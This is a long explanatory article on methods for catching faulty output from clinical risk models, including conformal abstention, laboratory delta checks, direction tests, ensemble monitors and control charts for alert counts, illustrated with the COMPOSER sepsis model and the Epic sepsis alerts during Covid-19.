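A patient can pass every range check and still be unlike anyone in the training data, because an unusual combination can consist of ordinary values. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that compares a new case with known cases and can be used to decide when a model should abstain. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* (2026) sets out the standard version, which works like this for sepsis:

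1. Set aside a group of patients whose outcomes are known and whom the model did not train on.
2. Give each of them a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what really happened. If the model put the risk of sepsis at 90% and the patient had sepsis, the score is 0.1. If it put the risk at 20%, the score is 0.8.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and find the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
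4. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible outcome would have, and keep the outcomes that score 0.7 or less.

If the model gives a new patient a 10% risk of sepsis, "sepsis" scores 0.9 and drops out, while "no sepsis" scores 0.1 and stays, so the answer is "no sepsis". If the predicted risk is 45%, the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, both outcomes stay, and the model abstains. The remaining outcomes will include the true one for at least 90% of new patients, if those patients resemble the group in step 1.

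COMPOSER applies the same idea to the patient's data rather than to the possible outcomes. Each hour, the model compresses the data into a short list of numbers and compares it with two reference sets from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. A list's strangeness is the negative sum of its cosine similarities to the others (how closely they point in the same direction). The model calculates the share of each reference set that is at least as strange as the new case. If the share is above 5% for either set, the patient gets a score. Otherwise the result is "indeterminate".

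For example, suppose each reference set has 1,000 members. If 30 members of the sepsis set and 200 of the other set are at least as strange as the new patient, the shares are 3% and 20%, and the model gives a score. If the second number is 12 instead of 200, both shares are below 5%, and the model gives no score.

In tests on more than 6 million patient-hours from two health systems, COMPOSER rejected about 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% of hours with it. Both rates are above 5%, probably because the developers had limited the missing data and prediction error in the reference sets, which made them cleaner than real records. Across the test groups, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all their relevant hours rejected. At the second health system, COMPOSER raised 78–86% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a plain neural network with the same number of inputs. This reduction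 can't all be attributed to abstention, because COMPOSER also handled old readings differently.

The method detects unfamiliar data, which are not always wrong. It may reject a correct record of a rare illness, or accept a false weight of 154 kg because it resembles the weights of plenty of real patients. It is also unclear what a nurse should do when a patient is labelled "indeterminate". Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest splitting the label by cause, so that a label indicating too little data could prompt an order for more blood tests.

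COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, found that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in the hospital over the next five months, compared with an expected 11.4% without the model. The study was not randomized, and the drop in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. It also didn't compare COMPOSER with a version that never abstained, so it can't show whether abstention helped.

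A later version combines abstention with two other safeguards. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, let the model make a prediction only if the patient had at least one vital sign and one laboratory result from the past 24 hours. They kept the conformal test, and if a score fell in an uncertain middle range, a language model searched the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis or of 18 conditions that resemble it. In a silent deployment in 2024, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25% to 58%, with no loss of sensitivity. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the system could raise an alert if sepsis was among its five most likely diagnoses, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first.

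Conformal prediction's guarantee can fail when a model is used on a different group of patients. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026), four versions of the method were set to include the right type of pancreatic cancer 95% of the time, but on a different group of patients, none did so more than about 85% of the time. The shortfall was much larger in a test outside medicine. *The dashboard says “perfect”* (2026) describes network intrusion software trained on one year's traffic and tested on another's. The method was set to include the right answer 90% of the time, but did so in at most 38% of cases and sometimes in only 2%.

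Even then, in all twelve trials, the software abstained far more often than it had on familiar traffic. A jump in abstentions can therefore warn of trouble before anyone knows which predictions were wrong. Shashikumar and colleagues had proposed a similar check for COMPOSER in 2021, in which a hospital could track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate results and adjust the model if that share rose.

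## Testing each score against medical knowledge

Besides checking the data that goes into a model, a hospital can test each score by comparing it with medical facts, the patient's earlier scores or a second calculation. Few hospitals have published accounts of doing this for prediction models, but clinical laboratories have tested their results this way for decades. They have also measured how often their rules hold back a result and which errors the rules catch.

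### How laboratories hold back doubtful results

A large laboratory produces more results than its specialists can read. Software therefore releases the results that pass a set of rules and holds the rest for a person to review, a practice called autoverification.

Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the rules at a 535-bed university hospital in Turkey, whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software holds a result if the analyzer reported a fault, if the value is outside set limits or if it is dangerous enough that someone should call the doctor. Other rules compare results from the same patient. For example, "direct" bilirubin is a portion of the total amount of that pigment, so it can't be larger than the total. Some blood tubes contain a potassium salt that prevents clotting by binding calcium. If a little of the salt gets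 into the wrong sample, potassium goes up and calcium goes down, so the software holds a potassium result above 7 mmol/L if calcium is also low.

The delta check compares a result with the patient's previous one. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 as a way to find samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. The Turkish hospital applies it if the patient had the same test in the past 90 days. The largest change it allows, as a percentage, is

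1.96 × √2 × √(A² + W²)

where A is the analyzer's own variation and W is the normal variation within one person, both in percent. The √2 is there because both results vary. If nothing has really changed, only about 5% of differences will exceed the limit. The limit for creatinine is 17.9%, so the software would hold a result of 1.2 mg/dL if last week's was 1.0. For sodium, which the body controls tightly, the limit is 5%.

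The software released 71% of results and held 29%. Only 21% of sample tubes got through without any manual review, because laboratories run many tests on one tube and a single odd result can stop it. Çinpolat could not calculate how many wrong results the software released, because nobody had compared its decisions with a specialist's for every sample. During testing, staff found that it was releasing some slightly wrong electrolyte results, caused by unstable voltage or changes in the water supply, so they narrowed its limits.

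*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports a spot check in which two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that the software had passed for release in a trial. They found no errors, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be almost 2%.

Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, tested delta checks on 43 Barcelona hospital reports known to be wrong. Intravenous fluid had contaminated the sample in 31 cases, and the label was wrong in the other 12. They set each limit to flag the most extreme 10% of changes seen in the hospital's patients.

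| Test | Change that triggers a flag | Contaminated samples caught | Mislabelled samples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | below −19% or above +22% | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Glucose | below −37% or above +68% | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
| Creatinine | below −25% or above +40% | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| Hemoglobin | below −18% or above +20% | 17 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Albumin | below −17% or above +21% | 9 of 18 | 5 of 5 |

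No single test caught more than 64% of the errors, but the five together caught all 43. Creatinine is good at exposing swapped samples because it differs a lot between people and changes little within one person. Glucose is less suitable because it changes with every meal. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* therefore advise laboratories to use delta checks only for frequently ordered tests whose results are stable within one person.

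The perfect score may overstate how well the method detects errors, because the sample included only the 43 that staff had already found by the usual procedure. The method also flags many reports. If the five test results varied independently, 41% of reports would have at least one flag, though the true figure is probably lower because the results are often correlated.

Some laboratories use delta checks in practice, but many do not. Schifman, Talbert and Souers collected 6,541 delta check alerts from 49 laboratories for *Delta check practices and outcomes*. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro cite estimates that only 25–40% of laboratories with autoverification use delta checks.

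A hospital can't copy these settings for risk scores. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a hospital with 500 patients gets 48,000 scores a day. Holding 29% of them would mean about 14,000 reviews a day, and even 1% would mean 480. A laboratory can also repeat a doubtful test or ask for a new blood sample, whereas running a model again on the same data usually gives the same score. Rules for scores therefore have to be narrower than laboratory rules, and software has to resolve most of the flags.

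### Limits and contradictions

The simplest output rule rejects any risk below 0% or above 100%. It is easy to implement and catches gross software faults, but it misses errors that produce plausible scores, like those in QRISK2.

Rules that compare a score with the patient's record or with another score are more useful. If the record shows that a surgeon removed a patient's appendix, software can flag a high risk of appendicitis. A patient's risk of dying in the next 24 hours can't be higher than the risk of dying in the next 30 days, so if one model gives 12% for the day and another gives 8% for the month, at least one is wrong. This check applies the bilirubin rule to predictions. It doesn't identify the faulty model, and it works only if both models count the same deaths. A model trained on deaths in the hospital may disagree with one that also counts deaths at home, even if both are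 working correctly.

Such rules need facts that the software may not have. In Turkey, data-security restrictions kept diagnoses out of the autoverification software. Men who have had their prostate removed should have almost no prostate-specific antigen in their blood, but the software could not identify them, so specialists had to release their very low results by hand.

Some rules that sound absolute also have exceptions. Surgeons usually leave a short stump when they remove an appendix, and in rare cases the stump becomes inflamed years later. A rule that deleted every appendicitis warning after an appendectomy would nearly always be right, but it would also delete warnings for the few patients with an inflamed stump, whose doctors are the least likely to consider appendicitis. Showing the score with a note about the contradiction is safer.

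### Making a patient worse on purpose

A direction test runs a model twice on the same patient, the second time with one input made more dangerous. The predicted risk should not fall. Pias and colleagues built a very large set of such tests for models that predict death in the hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data:

1. They chose five real patients who had survived and whose vital signs were in the healthy range.
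2. They replaced one vital sign, such as breathing rate, with values from across the range seen in real patients, keeping it abnormal for the full 48 hours with some random variation.
3. They did the same with two vital signs at once, and then with six.
4. They labelled a patient whose values stayed in a dangerous range as one who should get a high predicted risk, and counted how often each model agreed.

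With some further cases, including ones based on coma scores, this produced 177,507 test patients. Two doctors reviewed 18 of them, and the other labels came from published ranges for vital signs. The team tested three models most fully. One was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The other two were versions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for data that change over time. The channel-wise version processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

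| Model | Dangerous cases recognized, one abnormal vital sign | Dangerous cases recognized, several abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Pias and colleagues report that the models missed 66% of critical cases overall. A transformer, the newer type of network behind today's language models, responded better than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Of three models that combine many decision trees, a random forest responded to most vital signs, and the other two hardly reacted. Giving the LSTM extra synthetic examples of patients who died didn't reliably help.

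The 66% figure probably overstates how bad the models were. Nearly all of the test patients are variations on the same five people. They are also unusual, because someone who breathes dangerously slowly for two days will rarely have a perfect pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The labels are based on one abnormal reading rather than an observed death, and a patient with high blood sugar and nothing else wrong may well have a risk of death below 22%, the threshold that the models had to reach.

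Risk scores that move in the wrong direction are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on a threshold. When the team pushed all six vital signs into the dangerously high range, logistic regression gave every test patient a lower risk of death than the healthy original. The LSTM raised the risk in only about two-thirds of cases, while the channel-wise version raised it in more than 90%.

Logistic regression failed because it gives each input a single slope. In the training data, low temperatures were more strongly associated with death than high ones, so the model learned that risk falls as temperature rises. That is correct for a patient warming up from 33 °C but badly wrong for one with a fever of 41 °C. A sensible direction rule has to require that predicted risk does not fall as temperature moves further above or below the normal range.

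Documented examples of this kind of test come from research rather than hospital use. A hospital could run the test before switching a model on and again after each update, but only if the vendor lets the hospital submit records of invented patients.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than those without it.

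The pattern was true in the data. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. Suppose asthma patients would have a 15% risk of death with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while other patients have an 11% risk. The records would show 5% for asthma patients and 11% for the others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send home the asthma patients, and their risk would go back up to 15% or more. The model accurately predicts how such patients fared under the doctors' usual care, but the hospital needs to know how they would fare without that care.

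The most accurate of the 1990s models was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86. Nobody could see how it reached its predictions, but it had been trained on the same patients, so it had almost certainly learned the same pattern about asthma. The team could have corrected for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know about, so they chose logistic regression, although its AUROC was only 0.77.

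Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates risk as a sum of separate contributions:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of variables

Each f is a curve or a pair of values that a doctor can see on a graph. The graphs showed the lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received faster or more intensive care. On data from 14,199 patients, the readable model had an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846, so in this case the hospital would have lost no accuracy by using it.

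A direction rule for asthma would have caught the original error, but only if someone had thought to write one. A doctor reading the graphs can check every variable for odd patterns without anticipating the error. This works only if the doctor can recognize a medically implausible pattern and each variable's contribution to the score is simple enough to read.

The doctors can then set the asthma contribution to zero or to a higher value. Neither change gives the true risk of untreated asthma patients, because the records contain few of them, so the correction has to come from medical judgment.

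### Building the direction into the model

Developers can also prevent a model from learning a wrong-way pattern by training it with a monotonic constraint, which keeps predicted risk from falling as a chosen input gets worse. In a model made of decision trees, the software rejects any split that would give the group with the worse values a lower risk. Common tree-building programs offer this constraint as a setting.

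The constraint holds for every patient, including types of patients that nobody thought to test. But it also rules out real patterns that run the other way. Higher creatinine usually means worse kidney function, so a developer might require predicted risk to rise with it. But very low creatinine often reflects muscle loss in frail patients, who have a high risk of death. A constrained model would have to rank them as no riskier than patients with normal results. By design, each input to the logistic regression that Pias and colleagues tested could move predicted risk in only one direction, and the model never predicted high risk at both ends of a vital sign's range.

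A constraint can also fail to remove a pattern when another variable carries similar information. For example, if a developer prevents asthma from lowering the predicted risk, inhaler use may lower it instead.

### Scores that change too fast

A delta check is harder to set for risk scores than for creatinine. The laboratory formula is designed for stable patients, but a sepsis model is meant to detect patients who are becoming unstable. A jump from 5 to 60 in an hour may be the result of a mapping error or the first sign of an infection. A hospital could check which of the model's inputs changed. If the only change is that an old blood result has expired, software can flag the jump without anyone having to judge the patient's condition.

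Some changes in a model's output contradict a medical definition. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, use the term "model assertion" for a short piece of code that checks a model's outputs and records when they look wrong. One of their assertions checks a neural network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. European guidelines require the rhythm to last at least 30 seconds before it counts as atrial fibrillation, so if the model's output changes from normal to atrial fibrillation and back within 30 seconds, at least one of those outputs must be wrong.

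The assertion needs no diagnosis from a cardiologist, so it can run on every recording. Kang and colleagues hand-checked a sample of the outputs flagged by each of their assertions, most of which concerned video and self-driving cars, and at least 88% of each sample were real errors. Retraining the model with the flagged electrocardiograms raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 72.1%. They ran these tests on existing recordings, not on patients in a hospital. An assertion of this kind also misses steady errors, such as when a model calls a patient's rhythm normal for an hour while the patient is in atrial fibrillation.

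*New Epochs in AI Supervision* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI in radiology, suggests measuring how much a model's predictions vary when it gets the same input repeatedly. If a model should always give the same answer, any variation means something in the software has changed.

### Recalculating the score

If a model's formula is public, a hospital can recalculate some of its scores with separate software. Each pair of scores should match except for rounding, so the hospital doesn't need to choose a tolerance based on how much patients vary.

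If both calculators receive the same inputs, comparing their scores can reveal only errors in the formula. This would not have revealed the QRISK2 error, which was in the inputs. To find a mapping error, someone has to prepare the second set of inputs independently, for example by reading the patient's record and typing the values into an online calculator. That takes several minutes per patient, so it suits a small sample after each software update. The sample should include people with the diagnoses that affect the score most, because healthy patients' scores would match even if the software had lost every code for kidney disease.

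The developers of CLL-TIM and of the Michigan infection model used this method on real hospital systems, but only as one-time projects. Neither team described a comparison that runs continuously and warns staff when the results diverge.

An outsider can't recalculate a score if the vendor keeps the formula secret. Recalculation also can't show that the formula is any good, since two correct copies of a bad model will produce the same scores.

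### Comparison with other models

When a hospital can't recalculate a commercial model's output, it can train its own models for the same task. In *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) point out that most buyers of commercial AI can't measure its performance independently and depend on the vendor. Their prototype continuously measures the performance of a model that looks for bleeding on brain scans.

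In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford (2025) describe a check for each individual scan, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model. They trained five neural networks with different designs on 18,370 public brain scans. Each network checks the same scan as the commercial model for a bleed. The number that agree with the commercial model determines how much the radiologist should trust its result. If the commercial model reports a bleed, confidence should be higher than usual when all five networks agree, unchanged when three or four agree, and lower when two or fewer agree. If it reports no bleed, confidence should drop only when all five disagree.

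They tested the system on 2,919 Stanford scans, using an FDA-cleared commercial model. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement between the models was therefore a useful warning. The 138 scans on which all six models made the same mistake are the dangerous ones, because the system recommends that the radiologist be more confident. These scans were about 4% of cases, which Fang and colleagues describe as a small share, but they accounted for 23% of the commercial model's 592 errors. Most showed a very faint bleed or something that looks like one, such as a calcium deposit, and radiologists most need help with scans like these.

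The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues assumed, optimistically, that a radiologist would reread every low-confidence scan and always get it right. On that assumption, the warnings improved the accuracy of the commercial model's positive results by 4.7% where 30% of patients have a bleed and by 38% where 5% do, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases. For negative results, the warnings were clearly worthwhile only at 30%. At 5%, the model's negative results were already right 98% of the time, so the warnings improved accuracy by only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases.

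Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* attributes the favorable 30% figure to emergency departments. But in the team's own count of 8,935 scans, bleeds appeared in 35% of inpatient scans and only 6.5% of emergency department scans, which suggests the figure fits inpatients better. A hospital that relied on the summary might turn on the warnings for negative scans in its emergency department, where they are least useful.

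The test used scans that the team had already collected, and there are no published results yet from radiologists using the system in daily work. A hospital would need thousands of labelled scans for each task, although the benefit of more training data leveled off at around 10,000. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the system performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups. According to Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, the same laboratory has since developed a method that learns from ordinary radiology reports instead of special labels.

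The approach would be weaker for scores calculated from health records. Two sepsis models may use different scales, so a hospital would first have to decide what counts as disagreement. More importantly, both models would take their inputs from the same record, so a mapping error could distort both scores, and their agreement would falsely reassure a clinician.

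## Watching the flow of scores and alerts

Some faults show up only in totals. For example, when a drug is renamed, it may disappear from a model's inputs, and some patients who should trigger alerts no longer do. The remaining alerts look normal, but the daily count might fall from 50 to 40. Software can count alerts, scores and inputs as they arrive, so a hospital can monitor the totals without waiting to learn which patients fell ill.

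### Reminders that stopped

At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, software reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often disturbs the thyroid, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which kept searching for 40. A researcher found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder didn't appear during a demonstration on test patients, and staff fixed it the next day.

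*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) explains why the fault was so hard to see. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but they weren't due a reminder for a year. After that, the daily count fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. The team estimated that the software should have shown 33,293 reminders during the fault, but it showed 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.

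The team then graphed the daily count for each of the hospital's 201 active alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. They saw that the reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while the reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued as usual. Someone had apparently edited the wrong rule, adding conditions on sex and smoking status without specifying the values to match, so no child qualified. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 reminders.

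Two other faults at the hospital produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. After one software upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record contained reminders for mammograms and Pap smears. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on alert performance. The sample was small and self-selected, but the results fit what happened in Boston, where staff complained about extra alerts and did not notice missing ones.

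The Boston reminders followed simple rules and did not predict risk, but prediction models depend on the same kinds of codes, and their alerts can dwindle in the same way.

### Control charts

Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor models with control charts, which manufacturers have long used to catch faults in production. A control chart plots a figure over time, such as the share of patients with an alert each day, and shows the limits within which it normally varies. For a share, the usual limits are

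p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the normal share and n is the number of patients. The square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure varies by chance. In a hospital with 500 patients, of whom 5% normally have an alert, it comes to about 1 percentage point. The limits are therefore about 2% and 8%, and only one normal day in 370 falls outside them.

In a hospital with 50 patients, the standard deviation is about 3 points and the lower limit is below zero, so the alert rate could fall to zero without crossing it. A simpler rule, such as a warning after three days without an alert, would work better there.

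The formula assumes that each day brings a new set of patients, but many of today's patients were on the ward yesterday. Alert counts also tend to drop at weekends and grow over the years. Wright and colleagues allowed for both by fitting a line to the days when an alert was working properly:

expected alerts = a + b × date + c × weekend

where "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days. A hospital can then chart the gap between actual and expected alerts, and estimate the standard deviation from its own past figures instead of the formula.

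### Adding up small changes

Fixed limits treat each day separately, so the alert rate can rise from 5% to 6% and stay there for weeks without crossing 8%. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the small excesses together:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the day's distance from the normal rate in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. The chart gives an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h.

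Suppose the normal rate is 5%, the standard deviation is 1 point, k is 0.5 and h is 4. If the rate rises to 7%, z is 2 and the sum grows by 1.5 a day. It reaches 1.5, 3.0 and then 4.5, so the alarm comes on day 3. If the rate rises to only 6%, the sum grows by 0.5 a day. It reaches exactly 4 on day 8 and passes h on day 9.

Real figures vary from day to day, so the delay varies too. The table shows the average number of days to an alarm, calculated by assuming that daily figures are independent and normally distributed. Both charts detect only increases.

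| True alert rate | Fixed limit at 8% | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change, so the alarm is false) | 741 | about 340 |
| 6% | 44 | 8 |
| 7% | 6 | 3 |
| 9% | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The cumulative sum detects small changes much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, and with these settings it gives about twice as many false alarms. Hospitals can run both. To detect a drop in alerts, they also need a second sum that adds up shortfalls, using −z_t in place of z_t.

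Detecting the amiodarone fault would have called for a fixed baseline. If a hospital compares each month only with the month before, a count that falls by 1% of its original level each month will never look unusual, even though it falls 24% in two years.

A cumulative sum can also follow other measures. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in a trial at the University Hospital of Bern, where a model called BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Noori and colleagues used the same k and h to track the gap in AUROC between men and women, a measure that requires outcomes. For circulatory failure, the gap reached 0.31 in one 18-day period. The sum rose to 0.231, just above its limit of 0.225, and then fell back. Noori and colleagues think the spike reflected small numbers of patients rather than a lasting change.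 They had also estimated the normal variation from only two 18-day periods, so the limit was very uncertain.

### Comparing whole distributions

An alert rate depends only on how many patients score above the threshold. A hospital can detect other changes by comparing the whole distribution of scores, or of an input such as creatinine, with an earlier one.

The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, sorts values into bands and compares the share of patients in each:

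PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the baseline share in band i and aᵢ is the current share. Identical distributions give zero. Analysts commonly treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. Here is an invented example:

| Risk score | Baseline | This month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |

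The index is about 0.09, which counts as stable. But the number of high-risk patients has doubled, which is a large change for the nurses who answer the alerts. The usual cutoffs also don't adjust for the number of patients. With ten equal bands and only 100 current patients, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.09.

A two-sample test takes the number of patients into account by asking how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

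D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) is the share of baseline scores at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for current scores. With 1,000 scores in each group, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level. If 40% of patients scored 10 or less last month and 33% do this month, the gap is at least 7 points and the test gives an alarm.

With 100,000 scores in each group, a gap of 0.6 points is enough to trigger an alarm, so a large hospital will get alarms for changes too small to matter to patients or doctors. Scoring the same patient repeatedly makes this worse. The Epic Sepsis Model can score one patient 96 times in a day, and the standard test treats these nearly identical scores as if they came from 96 separate patients. Using one score per patient per day avoids most of this problem.

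Testing many inputs one by one can miss a change in how they go together. For example, the numbers of old patients and of patients with low blood pressure may stay the same while more of the old patients have low blood pressure. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares complete sets of values:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

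If the two groups come from the same distribution, patients resemble those in the other group as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. The analyst has to choose how to measure similarity, and with many inputs the test may need a very large number of patients to detect a real change.

### False alarms across many models

On normal days, 0.27% of values fall outside limits set at three standard deviations. A hospital that checks 100 models every day makes 36,500 checks a year, so it can expect about 99 false alarms. If it also charts 20 inputs for each model, it can expect nearly 2,000 more a year, or more than five a day. Staff who have to investigate them all will soon stop looking closely.

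Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay the real ones. The hospital would need limits at about 3.6 standard deviations to cut the 99 false alarms to one a month. A rise in the alert rate from 5% to 7% would then take an average of 18 days to trigger an alarm, instead of six.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For example, a hospital might accept one in ten alarms being false, and the software would adjust its limits as new results came in. This suits a team with limited time better than a separate limit for each chart, because a typical alarm is worth investigating.

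A British study shows how hard results are to interpret without such a correction. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring platform on two commercial AI tools that read chest X-rays. The platform is federated, meaning each hospital trust processes its own images and shares only summary results. The trusts ran 1,462 old X-rays through the tools to simulate live use.

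For each abnormality that a tool could report, the team first estimated how likely a positive result was for a patient of that age and sex. They then ran a risk-adjusted cumulative sum, in which a surprising result counts for more than an expected one. In the standard form of the method, when the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds, each result adds

ln(2/(1 + p)) if positive, or −ln(1 + p) if negative

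where p is the expected probability. A positive result adds 0.60 if p is 10% but only 0.29 if p is 50%. An influx of older patients, who have more abnormalities, therefore does not cause an alarm by itself.

Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs for each abnormality to set limits with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. They saw four signals, three for one tool and one for the other. Watching 40 abnormalities in both directions would make 80 charts, and at 5% per chart, four signals would be expected by chance. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance.

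Those results come from only one of the trusts, because the platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days and the team tried to extract the other trust's data after that period had ended. The team recommends keeping the data for longer. The amiodarone fault supports this, since it had no visible effect in its first year and a 30-day record could not have revealed it.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

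In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses reported too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the number of alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They lined up the hospitals' figures by the date of the first Covid-19 case. The table gives daily averages for some of the weeks.

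| Week starting | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, but much of the increase came from a drop in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. If only patients without alerts had gone, the original 953 alerts would have come to 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from additional alerts.

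A control chart would have warned hospitals earlier if they had charted the share rather than the daily count. With the eight weeks before the first case as a baseline, the upper limits are 10.3% for the share and 1,047 for the daily count. The share crossed its limit in the second week, when the count was still normal. The count came within five alerts of its limit in the third week and crossed it in the fourth, about when Michigan's nurses had lost patience with the alerts. A single hospital's figures would have been noisier than these combined ones.

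The early alarm would have reflected cancelled operations rather than a fault in the model. Later, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Many of these alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are stretched, and that hospitals' responses to the alerts were designed for bacterial sepsis and may not suit Covid-19. Switching off the alerts could therefore have been reasonable even if the model was working as designed. Epic has since updated the model, but a later study by Wong and colleagues found that version 2 still produces a high alert burden.

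### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried to detect data shifts that make a model worse and correct for them. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Each day, their model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. They simulated live use by training the model on earlier patients and testing it on later ones.

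Researchers tested several shift detectors on data they had deliberately corrupted with random noise or swapped variables. The best one passed old and new patients' data through a model and used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the outputs. It did not need the new patients' outcomes.

The real shifts were not always the ones a doctor might have expected. In 2015 two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, with a much more sensitive version, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, the detector responded to changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests, which help doctors diagnose heart failure and blood clots. A model can be sensitive to how often doctors order a test as well as to the results.

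Those two changes in testing also made the model less accurate for some patients. AUROC fell by 0.12 among people with respiratory diseases, whom doctors often test for heart failure and clots. After the change in BNP testing, it fell by 0.26 among people with nervous system diseases. Some of these groups were probably small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The detector's results also depended on the time window. It detected no shift when the team compared the whole pandemic period with the time before it, because the long window diluted a brief disruption. When the team moved a 14-day window through the same data, the detector found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

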